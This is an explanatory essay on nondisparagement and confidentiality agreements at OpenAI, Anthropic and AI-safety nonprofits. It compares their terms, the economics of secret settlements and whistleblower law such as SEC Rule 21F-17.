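A self-concealing clause usually becomes public only if someone refuses to sign, someone breaks the promise, or the company admits to it. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign helped expose OpenAI's clause. Habryka wrote on LessWrong that he was confident Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to sign a promise never to say anything bad about the company or anything that might hurt its business, and never to tell anyone about that promise. He based this on private information he could not share. He knew of no threat to vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

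Readers could not check this claim. Habryka would not say how many people were involved or whether his source had broken a contract by talking to him. One reader objected that people need to be able to trust each other's promises of secrecy, even those made to a company they oppose. Several current and former Anthropic staff wrote that they had signed no such agreement, including one who had left in June 2023 without being offered one. The statements from current staff were weak evidence, because OpenAI had also reserved these terms for the papers people signed when they left.

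Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish responded in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies* that the company had never tied nondisparagement to vested equity. It had, however, included "standard" nondisparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had since decided that this conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since June 1. McCandlish added that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. Cofounder Jack Clark confirmed that this was the company's official position.

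McCandlish expressed regret that some earlier agreements were "unclear" on whether signers could mention them. Habryka replied that this looked like a lie, because the agreements he knew of explicitly barred signers from mentioning the nondisparagement clause. He asked McCandlish to clarify.

McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement", only that anyone who had signed one could now say so, whatever the agreement said. McCandlish said Anthropic would still honor its own obligations, such as promises not to disparage a former employee or to keep an agreement confidential. The reply nearly conceded Habryka's point, though indirectly. Habryka felt that it did not answer the question, and asked for confirmation on the record that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign such agreements.

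The best evidence on who was right comes from Neel Nanda, a researcher who worked at Anthropic for six months, left in mid-2022, and has since quoted his agreement. According to Nanda, in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, both sides agreed to keep confidential the "terms and existence of this agreement" and the circumstances that led to it. Other Anthropic agreements may have followed the common template and protected only the "terms", which would fit McCandlish's description better. Nanda thought McCandlish might not have known about the version that explicitly covered the agreement's existence. Even so, someone who read only the first reply would have misunderstood what Nanda had signed.

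The rest of Nanda's agreement was milder than OpenAI's. He received a cash payment and had no equity to lose. Neither side could make a "disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, except in disclosures protected by British whistleblowing law and reports of crimes or regulatory breaches. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer, who explained the agreement and negotiated some changes. Nanda asked for and got two limited exceptions to the secrecy term, but did not push back on the concealed nondisparagement clause. He later wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered turning down the money.

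After Habryka's post, Nanda asked Anthropic to release him, and it released him from both promises entirely, not just for safety concerns. He then wrote that he had little to say against the company. He said he was broadly a fan and had recommended its safety teams to friends, though he worried about its willingness to push AI capabilities forward and wanted it to explain its reasons more clearly in public. A secret clause can hurt the company that uses it, because people who know of the practice have reason to doubt even sincere praise from former staff.

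Nanda did not think he was the person Habryka had in mind. If he was right, at least two people had been asked to sign such terms, but nobody outside the company can say whether the total is closer to two or fifty. Anthropic did not say in the thread whether it offered these agreements to people who resigned as well as to those it dismissed. One commenter asked why it had announced the change only after Habryka's post, when the OpenAI news had broken in May. Revising contracts takes time, but a signer bound to secrecy could not have known in June that the company no longer objected.

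### How the two companies' terms compare

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who was asked to sign | Departing employees, as a standard part of leaving | People offered severance, by default, and some staff on contracts outside the US |
| What a refusal put at risk | Vested equity, or the chance to sell it | In Nanda's case, a cash payment he was not otherwise owed |
| What signers had to keep secret | The terms, "now and forever"; Piper reported that even admitting the agreement existed was a breach | In Nanda's case, the terms and the agreement's existence |
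| Who could not disparage whom | Usually only the employee was bound | In Nanda's case, both sides were bound |
| Time and advice | As little as seven days in two documented cases | In Nanda's case, a lawyer at Anthropic's expense |
| After the terms became public | Released former staff unless the clause was mutual | Let everyone disclose the clause, and promised not to enforce it against safety concerns |

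Most of the Anthropic column is based on one man's contract and a cofounder's summary, so it may be too favorable to the company. Other signers may have had worse terms or less help.

On this evidence OpenAI treated its employees much worse, because it threatened to take something they had earned, while Anthropic offered Nanda something new. But the two practices did much the same damage to outsiders trying to learn about either company from people who had left. The cash compensated Nanda for his silence, but it didn't help a researcher who was deciding whether to join Anthropic and assumed from that silence that he had no criticisms. Habryka was therefore right that a clause can be fairly paid for and still mislead the public. The number of people silenced also matters, though, and OpenAI's terms probably bound many more.

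The two companies' remedies also differed. OpenAI released most former staff from their nondisparagement promises, but not those with mutual agreements. Anthropic allowed everyone, including people with mutual agreements, to disclose that their agreements existed. Its general statement freed them only to raise safety concerns, and anyone who wanted a broader release had to ask individually. Anthropic later added a commitment on such clauses to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

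### Learning from who stays silent

On May 30, 2024, about a week after OpenAI said it would release former staff from their agreements, a group of LessWrong users proposed a way to find out who was still bound. They borrowed the idea of a warrant canary from internet companies that had feared secret government demands for their customers' data. The canary was a statement on a company's website that it had never received such a demand. If the company later received one, it could delete the statement without mentioning the demand.

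*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* described a method that required nothing from people bound by these agreements. Former employees who were free to speak would say so publicly, and the authors would record their statements in a spreadsheet. As more people did this, everyone else's silence would become more conspicuous.

More than 500 people might have signed, according to an estimate made with an incomplete list of former staff. Only three had publicly reported being released. At least 12 people on the list were working on AI policy and six on safety evaluations, and nine in prominent jobs were named as examples.

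Corrections arrived quickly. Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the British AI Safety Institute, and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported that they had never signed. Beth Barnes of METR had signed but had recently been released. All four names were removed, and a vaguer phrase replaced the counts of 12 and six. The method was working in the sense that people were coming forward, but a third of the named examples had never signed, so the figure of 500 is better read as a rough upper limit than as an estimate of how many people signed.

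How much anyone can infer from silence depends on how often free people speak up. Suppose that half of a group are still bound, that none of those people say anything, and that each free person posts a statement with probability *p*. The chance that a silent person is bound is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − *p*)) = 1 / (2 − *p*)

If nine in ten people without such an agreement post publicly, a person's silence raises the chance that they have one from 50% to about 91%. If one in twenty posts, silence raises it only to about 51%.

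Very few of the people OpenAI released from their nondisparagement agreements seem to have said so publicly. The corrected version of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* still counted only five who had. Yet Piper, who commented under the post, was confident that OpenAI had released most signers. About half a dozen former employees she had talked to before the release later told her they had been released, many others confirmed the same, and nobody had told her they were left out. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email about their release, but OpenAI released them if they asked. The overwhelming majority of those who did get the email did not immediately comment in public.

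Piper's evidence has a gap because her sources were all people willing to talk to a reporter. A comment on *OpenAI Fallout*, another LessWrong post, pointed out that OpenAI could email only some former staff and still get favorable headlines, while the people it left out could not say they had been left out. Piper thought this unlikely because such a plan would be hard to keep secret, very unpopular and of little benefit to the company. Her reasoning seems right for ordinary employees but is less reassuring about a few senior people, particularly those whose clauses were mutual.

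Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been bound until recently and still had a financial interest in the company, listed other reasons for silence. Some people were still deciding what to say, or feared that OpenAI could retaliate in other ways. Most didn't want to attach their names to a controversy. Many didn't want to criticize their former employer anyway, so they may not have thought their release worth announcing. Barnes wrote that researchers hold back partly because a company can make life harder for their colleagues, and partly because they want people to see them as neutral experts.

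At least one person who was released from some of his promises could not safely say so, because he was still bound not to acknowledge that the agreement had ever existed. He had worked at OpenAI in 2017, and the company's email released him only from his promises not to disparage it or recruit its staff. He asked for permission to announce his release, and OpenAI gave it, though he thought he might have been unusually pedantic. Emails to people who left later avoided the problem by stating that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement.

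A company could also try to defeat the canary method by requiring signers to deny having signed. One commenter noted that warrant canaries rely on limits to the American government's power to compel false statements, and that those limits might not apply to private contracts. A court might well refuse to enforce a requirement to lie, and it is hard to imagine a company suing someone for failing to, but the threat alone could make it harder to trust people who say they haven't signed.

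### Regulators and evaluators who have signed

The canaries post expressed the most alarm about people who had left OpenAI to help regulate or evaluate it. It argued that it was hard to trust anyone to do this while bound not to criticize the company. Hilton disagreed. People in such jobs usually avoid disparaging companies anyway, so as not to seem partisan, and several of the jobs required them to give up their equity. Some may have forgotten the clause or never noticed it. He thought it unfair to accuse anyone of a serious breach of trust without evidence that the promise had affected their work.

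Part of the disagreement was about what OpenAI's agreement forbade. It barred signers from interfering with the company's relationships with investors, suppliers and others. The paper interprets this as covering almost anything that might make OpenAI less valuable, as many regulations would. Hilton's reading, that it banned stealing business relationships, is more natural, and a note added to the paper acknowledges that he might be right. The separate ban on disparagement covered statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and an official who publishes an accurate test result could argue that the purpose was to inform the public. But an evaluator with millions of dollars in unsold equity might not want to rely on that argument.

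Hilton's demand for evidence is fair to the individuals but hard for anyone to meet. An evaluator who softened a report because of a secret promise would produce the same text as one who thought the model was safe. The evaluator may not know which happened. This is why rules on conflicts of interest generally require people to disclose a conflict without waiting for proof that it has influenced them. One commenter observed that knowing an official owns OpenAI equity is different from knowing that she has also made promises to the company in order to keep it. The secrecy term prevents her from disclosing those promises.

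Hilton went on to suggest that people taking independent leadership positions should state that they have no conflicts of interest, including legal obligations, and he suggested a consistent policy on selling equity. So the two sides ended up fairly close on disclosure.

The case for a duty to disclose seems strong for people who regulate AI companies, run government testing institutes or sign evaluations that the public relies on. They would only have to say which company they had made a promise to and roughly what the promise restricted. They could keep the payment and their reasons for leaving private. Listing ordinary confidentiality agreements matters less, since anyone can guess from a résumé that a former OpenAI employee has one. There is also little reason to extend the duty to every researcher who once took severance.

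A duty to disclose would require some people to break a contract. The simplest solution is for the government or evaluator to ask each candidate, before appointing them, whether any promise limits what they may say about a company the job concerns, and to give them time to get the company's permission to answer. The 2017 employee got this permission by email. Few companies would want to defend a refusal in public, because they would be insisting that one of their own regulators hide a promise to them. If the company did refuse, the candidate could withdraw without explaining why, though this would let the company keep a well-qualified critic out of the job.

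As a compromise, someone bound by such an agreement could report it confidentially to an ethics officer. The institute could then keep them away from decisions about their former employer, but readers of a published evaluation would still not know that one of its authors had promised not to criticize the company. Even public disclosure isn't enough if the person's job includes publishing bad news about the company, because the promise still prevents them from doing it. They need a written release, or someone else should handle that company.

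## Settlements and disputes at safety nonprofits

An employer that settles a dispute pays the claimant to drop a legal claim, and often to stay silent too. Nobody knows how many American settlements include a secrecy term, because the contracts are private. *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) presents anecdotal evidence suggesting that most do. Nearly all of these terms cover the amount paid. Many also forbid the claimant to discuss what happened, and one contract set damages at $750,000 for each violation. Most research on secret settlements concerns injured consumers and harassed employees, but the bargaining works in much the same way at an AI company or a safety nonprofit.

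### Why silence raises the price

Ruth, the invented researcher, settled a claim that her company had pushed her out for reporting her manager. Suppose the claim would otherwise have gone to trial, where it was worth $200,000 (her chance of winning multiplied by what she would win), and that a trial would have cost each side $80,000. Ruth could expect to end up with $120,000, so she should accept any offer above that. The company could expect to lose $280,000, so it should pay any amount below that. They can settle anywhere between the two figures, and the $160,000 gap is their combined saving from avoiding a trial.

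Now suppose that Ruth's silence is worth $500,000 to the company and that she would not give up the right to talk for less than $50,000. This raises the minimum she would accept by $50,000 and the maximum the company would pay by $500,000.

| | Without silence | With silence |
|---|---|---|
| Least Ruth should accept | $120,000 | $170,000 |
| Most the company should pay | $280,000 | $780,000 |
| Halfway between | $200,000 | $475,000 |
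| Joint gain from settling | $160,000 | $610,000 |

If they agree on the midpoint, Ruth gets $275,000 more for promising silence. Silence costs her $50,000, so she gains $225,000, and the company gains the same amount.

Neither signer has a financial reason to count the harm to anyone else. Suppose that because Ruth keeps quiet, three more people go to work for the same manager and suffer $1 million of harm between them. The two signers still together gain $450,000 from her silence, even though it does other people more than twice as much harm. At a nonprofit, the outsiders include donors, and a director who buys silence with charitable funds may be spending donors' money to keep them from learning something that would have changed their minds about giving.

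The $500,000 also depends on what Ruth knows and has little to do with the strength of her legal claim. A researcher with a weak claim who knows about a failed safety test may get a better offer than a colleague with a strong claim and nothing embarrassing to disclose. Ruth's lawyer would have to negotiate carefully, because demanding money not to publish something can amount to extortion.

Daughety and Reinganum (1999), in *Hush money*, modeled one reason silence is valuable, which is that it hides a defendant's role from other people with claims. In their model there may be a second victim who does not yet know that the defendant harmed her. A trial in the first victim's case is certain to alert her. An open settlement is less likely to, and a confidential settlement is the least likely of all. If a second claim would cost the company $1 million, and a confidential settlement leaves a 50%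 chance that the second victim finds out, then compared with a trial it saves the company

(1 − 0.5) × $1,000,000 = $500,000.

The company can get some of this saving without paying for secrecy. If an open settlement has a 70% chance of alerting the second victim, it saves the company $300,000, and secrecy adds only $200,000 more. The company should then pay at most $580,000 for an open settlement. The table's lower figure of $280,000 is based on the assumption that an open settlement attracts as much attention as a trial, which is probably too pessimistic.

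In this model the second victim unknowingly pays for some or all of the hush money, because the company gives the first victim part of what it expects to save by not compensating the second. Daughety and Reinganum give the example of a chemical leak at a Xerox plant in New York State, which two families blamed for illnesses that included a rare cancer in a teenage girl. In 1988 Xerox paid the families about $4.75 million and relocated them, without admitting liability. The judge sealed the records and barred both sides from discussing the matter publicly. Neighbors who had attributed their own illnesses to other causes were therefore less likely to learn otherwise.

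In the model, allowing secrecy always helps the first plaintiff and hurts later ones. The average plaintiff sometimes gains, partly because secrecy usually leads to more settlements, which saves trial costs. Surprisingly, defendants sometimes lose, because a plaintiff who offers one price with secrecy and another without it can use the defendant's choice to tell defendants apart and charge some more. Daughety and Reinganum concluded that neither a general ban nor general permission was always best, and preferred to leave the decision to judges. They called their results suggestive, since the model leaves out both the value people place on privacy and the risk that a hidden danger will keep hurting people. Moss (2007), in *Illuminating Secrecy*, also found that the economic arguments supported both sides, and so gave no reason to oppose a ban.

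Daughety and Reinganum's later model, *Secrecy and Safety* (2005), adds a danger that continues after the settlement, which matters most in AI safety. In the model, a firm sells a product, learns from customers' injuries how safe it is, and then decides whether to keep the technology or replace it. If the firm settles confidentially, new customers cannot see the earlier injuries and victims cannot pool their evidence, so the average product is less safe. But customers know that the firm settles in secret and may buy less, so a firm can sometimes earn more by committing to openness, provided it can prove cheaply that it is keeping the commitment. Similarly, a nonprofit that lets former staff speak freely might attract donors and recruits more easily, because they would have more reason to believe the praise they hear.

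### The case for secrecy, and how much claimants gain from it

Some claimants want secrecy too. Gloria Allred, a lawyer who has represented many victims of sexual harassment, has written that victims often don't want their families, coworkers or future employers to know what happened. This concern is stronger in a field as small as AI safety, where a claimant's next employer may well know the last one socially.

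A settlement also leaves the accusation unproven. An employer that expects to win in court may still pay $50,000 to avoid spending $80,000 on its defense, and many people who heard of the payment would take it as a confession. The accused manager would have no verdict to cite in their defense. In an organization with ten staff, leaving out the manager's name would do little to hide who it was.

The other main argument is that secrecy gets claimants more money, sooner. Engstrom and colleagues quote the judge and economist Richard Posner, who wrote that a plaintiff will ordinarily be happy to agree to confidentiality because it "will enable a quicker and larger settlement". Debra Katz, one of the lawyers now helping Wynn-Williams fight Meta's order, and a colleague wrote to the EEOC in 2019 that without the leverage of secrecy, victims would be much less likely to get any compensation. But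 a promise that helps a claimant negotiate can become a burden years later. Nanda, for example, came to think he had undervalued his freedom to speak when he signed Anthropic's agreement.

Research on claimants' attitudes suggests that secrecy is mostly the defendant's wish. Bachar (2025), in *Just Tort Settlements*, asked a representative sample of 500 Americans about each of two imaginary disputes, one over a defective product and one over sexual harassment. In both, people were more willing to accept a public settlement than a confidential one, and less willing to settle with a repeat wrongdoer. Larger offers made them more willing to settle, even confidentially. This fits the example, in which Ruth loses something by staying silent but the company can easily afford to compensate her. But the participants had no real dispute or legal bills, and people who did might accept less money for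 their silence.

Restricting secrecy does not appear to stop most cases from settling, which suggests that employers don't pay mainly for silence. In Stanford Law School's *Secret Settlement Reform* (2026), Engstrom and colleagues examined more than a quarter of a million cases filed in Los Angeles before and after California limited secrecy in settlements of harassment and discrimination claims. Filings of the affected cases may have fallen slightly, and at most a modest share took longer to resolve. Nearly two dozen lawyers interviewed for the study said that cases still settled and that the sums had held steady or risen. Only one thought claimants had lost leverage, and only in about 10% of cases.

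The evidence on settlement amounts is weaker than the evidence on filings because it rests on lawyers' impressions. *The Impact of Banning Confidential Settlements on Discrimination Dispute Resolution* (Bullock and Hersch, 2024) did find a small decrease in settlements in federal court and arbitration after states passed such bans. Employers may also have found other ways to keep employees silent. Legal Dive described a study of New Jersey's ban which found that employers' lawyers became more likely to recommend nondisparagement clauses.

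Still, the predicted collapse in settlements did not happen, so in most cases silence is probably worth less to the employer than the $500,000 in Ruth's example. California still lets the parties hide the amount and the claimant's identity, which Engstrom and colleagues think is the most likely reason the law disrupted so little. Hiding the amount spares the employer many similar demands, and hiding the claimant's name protects her privacy, but neither stops her from warning people about what happened. The Los Angeles results may not apply to AI companies, because an AI company might value silence about a dangerous model far more than an ordinary employer values silence about a bad manager.

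### Settlements with public terms

OpenAI's August 2026 settlement with the US Department of Justice shows how much outsiders can learn when the terms are public. The department had investigated how OpenAI and its subsidiary Statsig advertised jobs in a program through which employers sponsor foreign workers for permanent residence. Employers in the program must first look for qualified US workers. The *Settlement Agreement* records the department's finding that the companies made applicants for these jobs apply by mail, although they accepted electronic applications for other jobs. The department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers* reports its finding that OpenAI had also advertised some of the jobs on the radio late at night.

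OpenAI and Statsig agreed to pay a $1.2 million penalty and set aside up to $2 million in back pay for applicants. They must report to the Justice Department every six months for three years. Fewer than ten positions were at issue, so the maximum total is more than $320,000 per position. The agreement includes OpenAI's denial of the allegations and bars anyone from treating the settlement as an admission. It contains no confidentiality or nondisparagement clause, and OpenAI has said that it disagrees with the findings. A spokesman said the company settled to move forward with the sponsorship program, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Settles Worker Discrimination Allegations With DOJ* (2026).

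A reader can therefore compare the accusation with the denial, see what OpenAI paid, and check later whether it changed its advertisements. If an individual applicant had sued and settled privately, the public might have learned only that the case had ended. But the settlement is weak evidence that companies will readily settle with employees without confidentiality, because the department had no private reason to accept money in exchange for confidentiality, and OpenAI needed the government's approval to keep sponsoring workers.

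The bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX led to another group of unusually visible settlements, this time paid by nonprofits. FTX and its foundation had given large sums to organizations in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and funds much AI safety work. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the managers of its estate asked for the money back to repay creditors. Bankruptcy law can let an estate recover gifts from recipients who did nothing wrong.

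Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in the United States and Britain that housed several of the movement's main organizations, paid the FTX estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation. In *EV updates*, the charities announced that they expected the settlements to resolve matters with the estate permanently, and that they would turn their projects into independent organizations. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research on existential risk, also said publicly that it had returned all its FTX funds. Altogether, the estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without litigation, according to a passage quoted in *FTX examiner report*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

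Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organization, had received about $4 million and spent nearly all of it by the time FTX collapsed. Habryka wrote that Lightcone offered the FTX estate a large fraction of its remaining assets and cash, and that the estate refused without making a counteroffer.

This openness was partly a legal requirement, because the estate had to file its larger proposed settlements, though not the smaller ones, on the court's public docket. But nonprofits also had a reason to publicize their settlements, because other grantees had received similar demands. BERI's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum explained that many readers had FTX money and might face the same proceedings. In *Hush money*, one defendant pays to keep later claimants from finding out about each other. The estate, however, was a single claimant facing many defendants, who could help each other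 by sharing what they knew.

People were still careful about what they said. *FTX examiner report* urged readers to assume that the estate's lawyers would see their comments. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* gave the same warning and noted that the deadline for new claims against grantees had passed in November 2024. Someone in a legal dispute may keep quiet on a lawyer's advice without having promised anything, and this silence usually ends when the dispute does.

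### The dispute over Nonlinear

Nonlinear is a small organization that helps start and fund AI safety projects. In September 2023 Ben Pace, who worked on LessWrong, published a long post there about how Nonlinear had treated its workers. He relied mainly on two former workers, whom he gave pseudonyms. In December Nonlinear published a much longer reply, with messages and other records, arguing that the workers' accusations were false or misleading and that Pace had trusted unreliable sources. No court appears to have ruled on the matter, and readers who studied both documents came to different conclusions.

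Much of the argument was about whether Pace had been fair. Shortly before he published, Nonlinear asked for another week to gather evidence and threatened to sue for libel if he didn't wait. Pace published anyway. He had already heard Nonlinear's side in a long call, and his defenders argued that a delay would have exposed his sources to pressure. His critics replied that a week was a short time to wait to check claims that could ruin people's reputations. Pace also paid each of his two main sources $5,000. The payments can be seen as compensation for the risk of speaking, much as a settlement compensates people for silence, but they also gave skeptics a reason to doubt the sources.

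The critics seem right that Pace should have waited the week for Nonlinear's evidence. It might not have changed his conclusions, but readers would have seen both sides at once instead of three months apart. Nonlinear's threat to sue was a poor way to ask for more time, because it made the organization look as though it wanted to suppress the post.

If the former workers had signed a nondisparagement agreement in return for severance pay, Nonlinear could have taken legal action against them for criticizing it without having to prove that anything they said was false. The public, including people deciding whether to work there, would probably have seen neither the accusations nor the evidence against them. The workers would have had some money, and Nonlinear's founders would have avoided months of public argument over claims they considered false.

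### Wave and the debate over severance terms

Commenters on Pace's post discussed the principle that people should feel comfortable telling others in the field about a former employer. One commenter agreed but pointed out that nondisparagement clauses were common in ordinary business, and that at least one organization well regarded in the community used them. He had worked at that organization and had to check whether he could name it.

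The organization was Wave, a mobile money company operating in Africa with close ties to effective altruism. Lincoln Quirk, a co-founder, confirmed that Wave required people it fired or laid off to agree to nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms in order to receive severance pay. As far as he knew, it did not ask this of current staff or of people who resigned without severance. Quirk thought the terms had prevented some unfair criticism, but said the discussion was making him wonder whether to change them.

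Wave's terms led Habryka to distinguish between keeping a confidence and secretly promising to say nothing bad. He had recommended Wave to job seekers for years and now felt that it had paid people to mislead him. Quirk thought this was an overreaction, and guessed that about three quarters of the larger startups backed by Y Combinator, a prominent investor, had similar templates. Others doubted that Wave's founders had ever thought about the clause, since busy executives tend to use whatever their lawyers provide.

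That excuse is plausible for a company's first few severance agreements, but less so after employees start to object. At least two people at Wave had objected. One got her terms changed. She said later that she could afford to give up the severance, while some colleagues could hardly afford to wait a few extra days. When the former employee who had raised the subject questioned the clause, the company referred him to someone else, and he apparently ran out of time and signed. He did not think his family needed the money, but it was enough that he didn't want to risk losing it. A former employee whose deadline Wave had extended called short deadlines perhaps the most antisocial part of the practice, because people who have just lost a job have a lot else to deal with.

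The man who first raised the subject disagreed that the clause forced him to praise the company. He said that if people asked about his time at Wave, he would not talk about it. This is more honest than selective praise, but it tells listeners little unless they know why he is refusing.

Another commenter, much like the economists, said that Wave and the people it dismissed had each gained from the agreements at the expense of future employees and others who were not part of the deal. He thought the signers deserved some of the blame, and suggested that Habryka offer to reimburse friends who turned down severance to speak freely. In Ruth's example, outsiders who stood to lose $1 million from her silence would pay her more than the company did.

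Outsiders who would benefit from the information seldom know in advance that they would. A person who might join the company in two years has no reason to pay Ruth today, and nobody can judge what her information is worth before hearing it. The commenter doubted that one former employee's account of Wave would have been worth much to anyone, because otherwise someone would have refused to sign. But people may sign even when their information is valuable, because the person who refuses bears the whole loss while strangers get most of the benefit. A large donor could partly solve this problem with a standing fund for people who turn down such terms, although it would have to avoid rewarding exaggerated complaints.

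The most interesting defense of Wave was that a single employer might mislead people by dropping its nondisparagement clause. A job seeker who doesn't know that most companies silence their critics will hear more complaints about one that doesn't, and may think it is worse. This is a real drawback of acting alone, particularly for an organization that competes with ordinary companies for staff. The drawback would be smaller for safety nonprofits, which mostly recruit from a community that discusses these terms, and an organization can reduce it by telling applicants that its former staff are free to criticize it.

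### Leverage Research

The case of Leverage Research shows that an agreement can keep people quiet even if it would be hard to enforce in court. Leverage was a nonprofit that studied psychology and social change and had ties to the early effective altruism movement. When its original group broke up in 2019, members agreed on what they would share about their time there. Some former members felt that the agreement stopped them from speaking about bad experiences, while others saw it as an informal understanding meant to protect people's privacy.

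Both descriptions could be accurate. Members had shared much about their private lives as part of the group's psychological work, so they had more reason than most colleagues to want discretion. But a promise that protects one person's secrets can also keep another from describing her own experience, especially if nobody is sure how to separate the two.

In October 2021 a former member published a long critical account of Leverage, and the organization later released former members from the arrangement. The release mattered even if no court would have enforced the promise. One person in the debate over Wave said he would worry more about breaking his word than about a lawsuit. A lawyer's opinion that the agreement was invalid would do little to reassure someone like him, but a release would let him speak with a clear conscience.

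## US federal, British and EU limits on private agreements

The law overrides some promises of silence even if the employer doesn't release the signer, but it rarely cancels the whole contract. If a statute voids a nondisparagement clause only where it blocks reports to a regulator, the signer can report to the regulator but still can't disparage the employer to friends or reporters. She can normally keep her severance pay as well.

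Some laws only make a clause unenforceable, so it may still deter people from speaking. Others penalize the employer for using the clause at all, so a regulator can act before anyone has tried to speak.

### Reports to the securities regulator

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, adopted Rule 21F-17 in 2011. The rule prohibits anyone from impeding a person's direct communication with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It protects employees, former employees, customers and investors, but only when they communicate with the SEC, and only about possible securities violations, such as a company misleading its investors.

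The first case under the rule, in 2015, was against the engineering contractor KBR. When KBR interviewed employees in internal investigations, it had them sign a statement that it could discipline or fire them for discussing the interview without its lawyers' approval. The SEC did not know of anyone whom the statement had stopped from reporting, but KBR paid $130,000, changed the wording and agreed to contact US employees who had signed the statement since August 2011.

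Penalties have since grown. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in January 2024 over agreements with its clients. Those who accepted a credit or settlement of more than $1,000 had to keep the agreement's existence and the facts of their dispute secret. They could respond to SEC inquiries but could not contact the agency first.

The rule's wording is "no person", so it also binds private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. These awards are worth 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million. Private AI companies also sell securities to investors and often to their own staff.

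Ruth, the invented researcher, could therefore use the rule if her company had told investors that it tested every model thoroughly and she knew it had skipped a test. If the company had told investors nothing about testing, the skipped test might not involve securities law. She would also have to be careful about whom she told first, because the Supreme Court held in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the SEC's whistleblower program, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report internally, but mainly at listed companies and their contractors. Someone at a private AI company who tells only her manager may have neither protection. OpenAI's staff would gain the Sarbanes-Oxley protection for internal reports if the company listed its shares.

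### The complaint against OpenAI

In 2024 anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about the company's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. On July 1 they sent a seven-page letter about the complaint to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler. The Washington Post (2024) obtained the letter and wrote about it on July 13.

The letter alleged four violations:

- OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
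- Employees needed the company's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, although the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress had created to encourage whistleblowers.

The KBR case is a close precedent for the allegation about consent, and the J.P. Morgan case for the one about secrecy. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's old agreements and to check whether its corrections went far enough. They wanted OpenAI penalized even if it had already reformed, to warn other AI companies, and pointed out that KBR had paid a penalty despite agreeing to fix its wording.

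The agreements attached to the complaint do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check every allegation, but the exit papers that Vox published support the allegation about secrecy. If the agreements said what the letter alleged, the legal case was strong, because the SEC does not have to show that anyone stayed silent.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has campaigned against restrictive NDAs for over a decade, obtained a copy of the letter. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quotes his view that OpenAI's practices "appear to cast a chilling effect" on whistleblowers. His staff asked the company for records on July 19 and July 29. On August 1 he wrote to Sam Altman with three questions, to answer by August 15:

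- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, and could it supply the new versions?
- How many employees had asked the company since the start of 2023 for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and had it agreed?
- How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced in that period, and how had they ended?

Grassley's shrewdest question was how many employees had asked for permission to talk to the SEC. Employees do not need their employer's permission to do so, and any who asked presumably thought they did, so any number above zero would have been awkward for the employer.

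OpenAI's public answers were not quite consistent. Five U.S. senators had asked the company to confirm it would not enforce permanent nondisparagement agreements. Jason Kwon replied on July 31 that it would not enforce them unless they were mutual, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024). A day later, a spokeswoman said OpenAI had "voided" the provisions for "all current and former employees", according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). She added that its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency. The difference should not affect reports to the SEC, which the rule already protects, but it could matter a great deal to someone with a mutual agreement who wanted to talk to a journalist.

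Grassley's spokeswoman said at the time that OpenAI had not yet provided the documents his staff had requested. Neither side seems to have published any answers to his three questions. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action over the complaint. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence about the complaint's merits, because the SEC seldom comments on investigations and can drop one for many reasons. The politics also changed when Gensler left in January 2025 and President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that the letter had cited as a reason to act. The SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty, so it can still seek one over agreements OpenAI used in early 2024.

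### Immunity for revealing trade secrets

A whistleblower often cannot explain a violation without revealing something the company could call a trade secret. Since 2016 a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), has given people immunity under federal and state trade secret law if they reveal the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in a court filing made under seal, which keeps them out of the public record.

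Employers must mention this immunity in contracts that govern trade secrets, including contracts with contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves out the notice can still sue the employee, but cannot recover its legal fees or extra damages for willful misconduct. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* lists the statute among the laws that OpenAI's agreements may have violated, according to the whistleblowers' lawyers.

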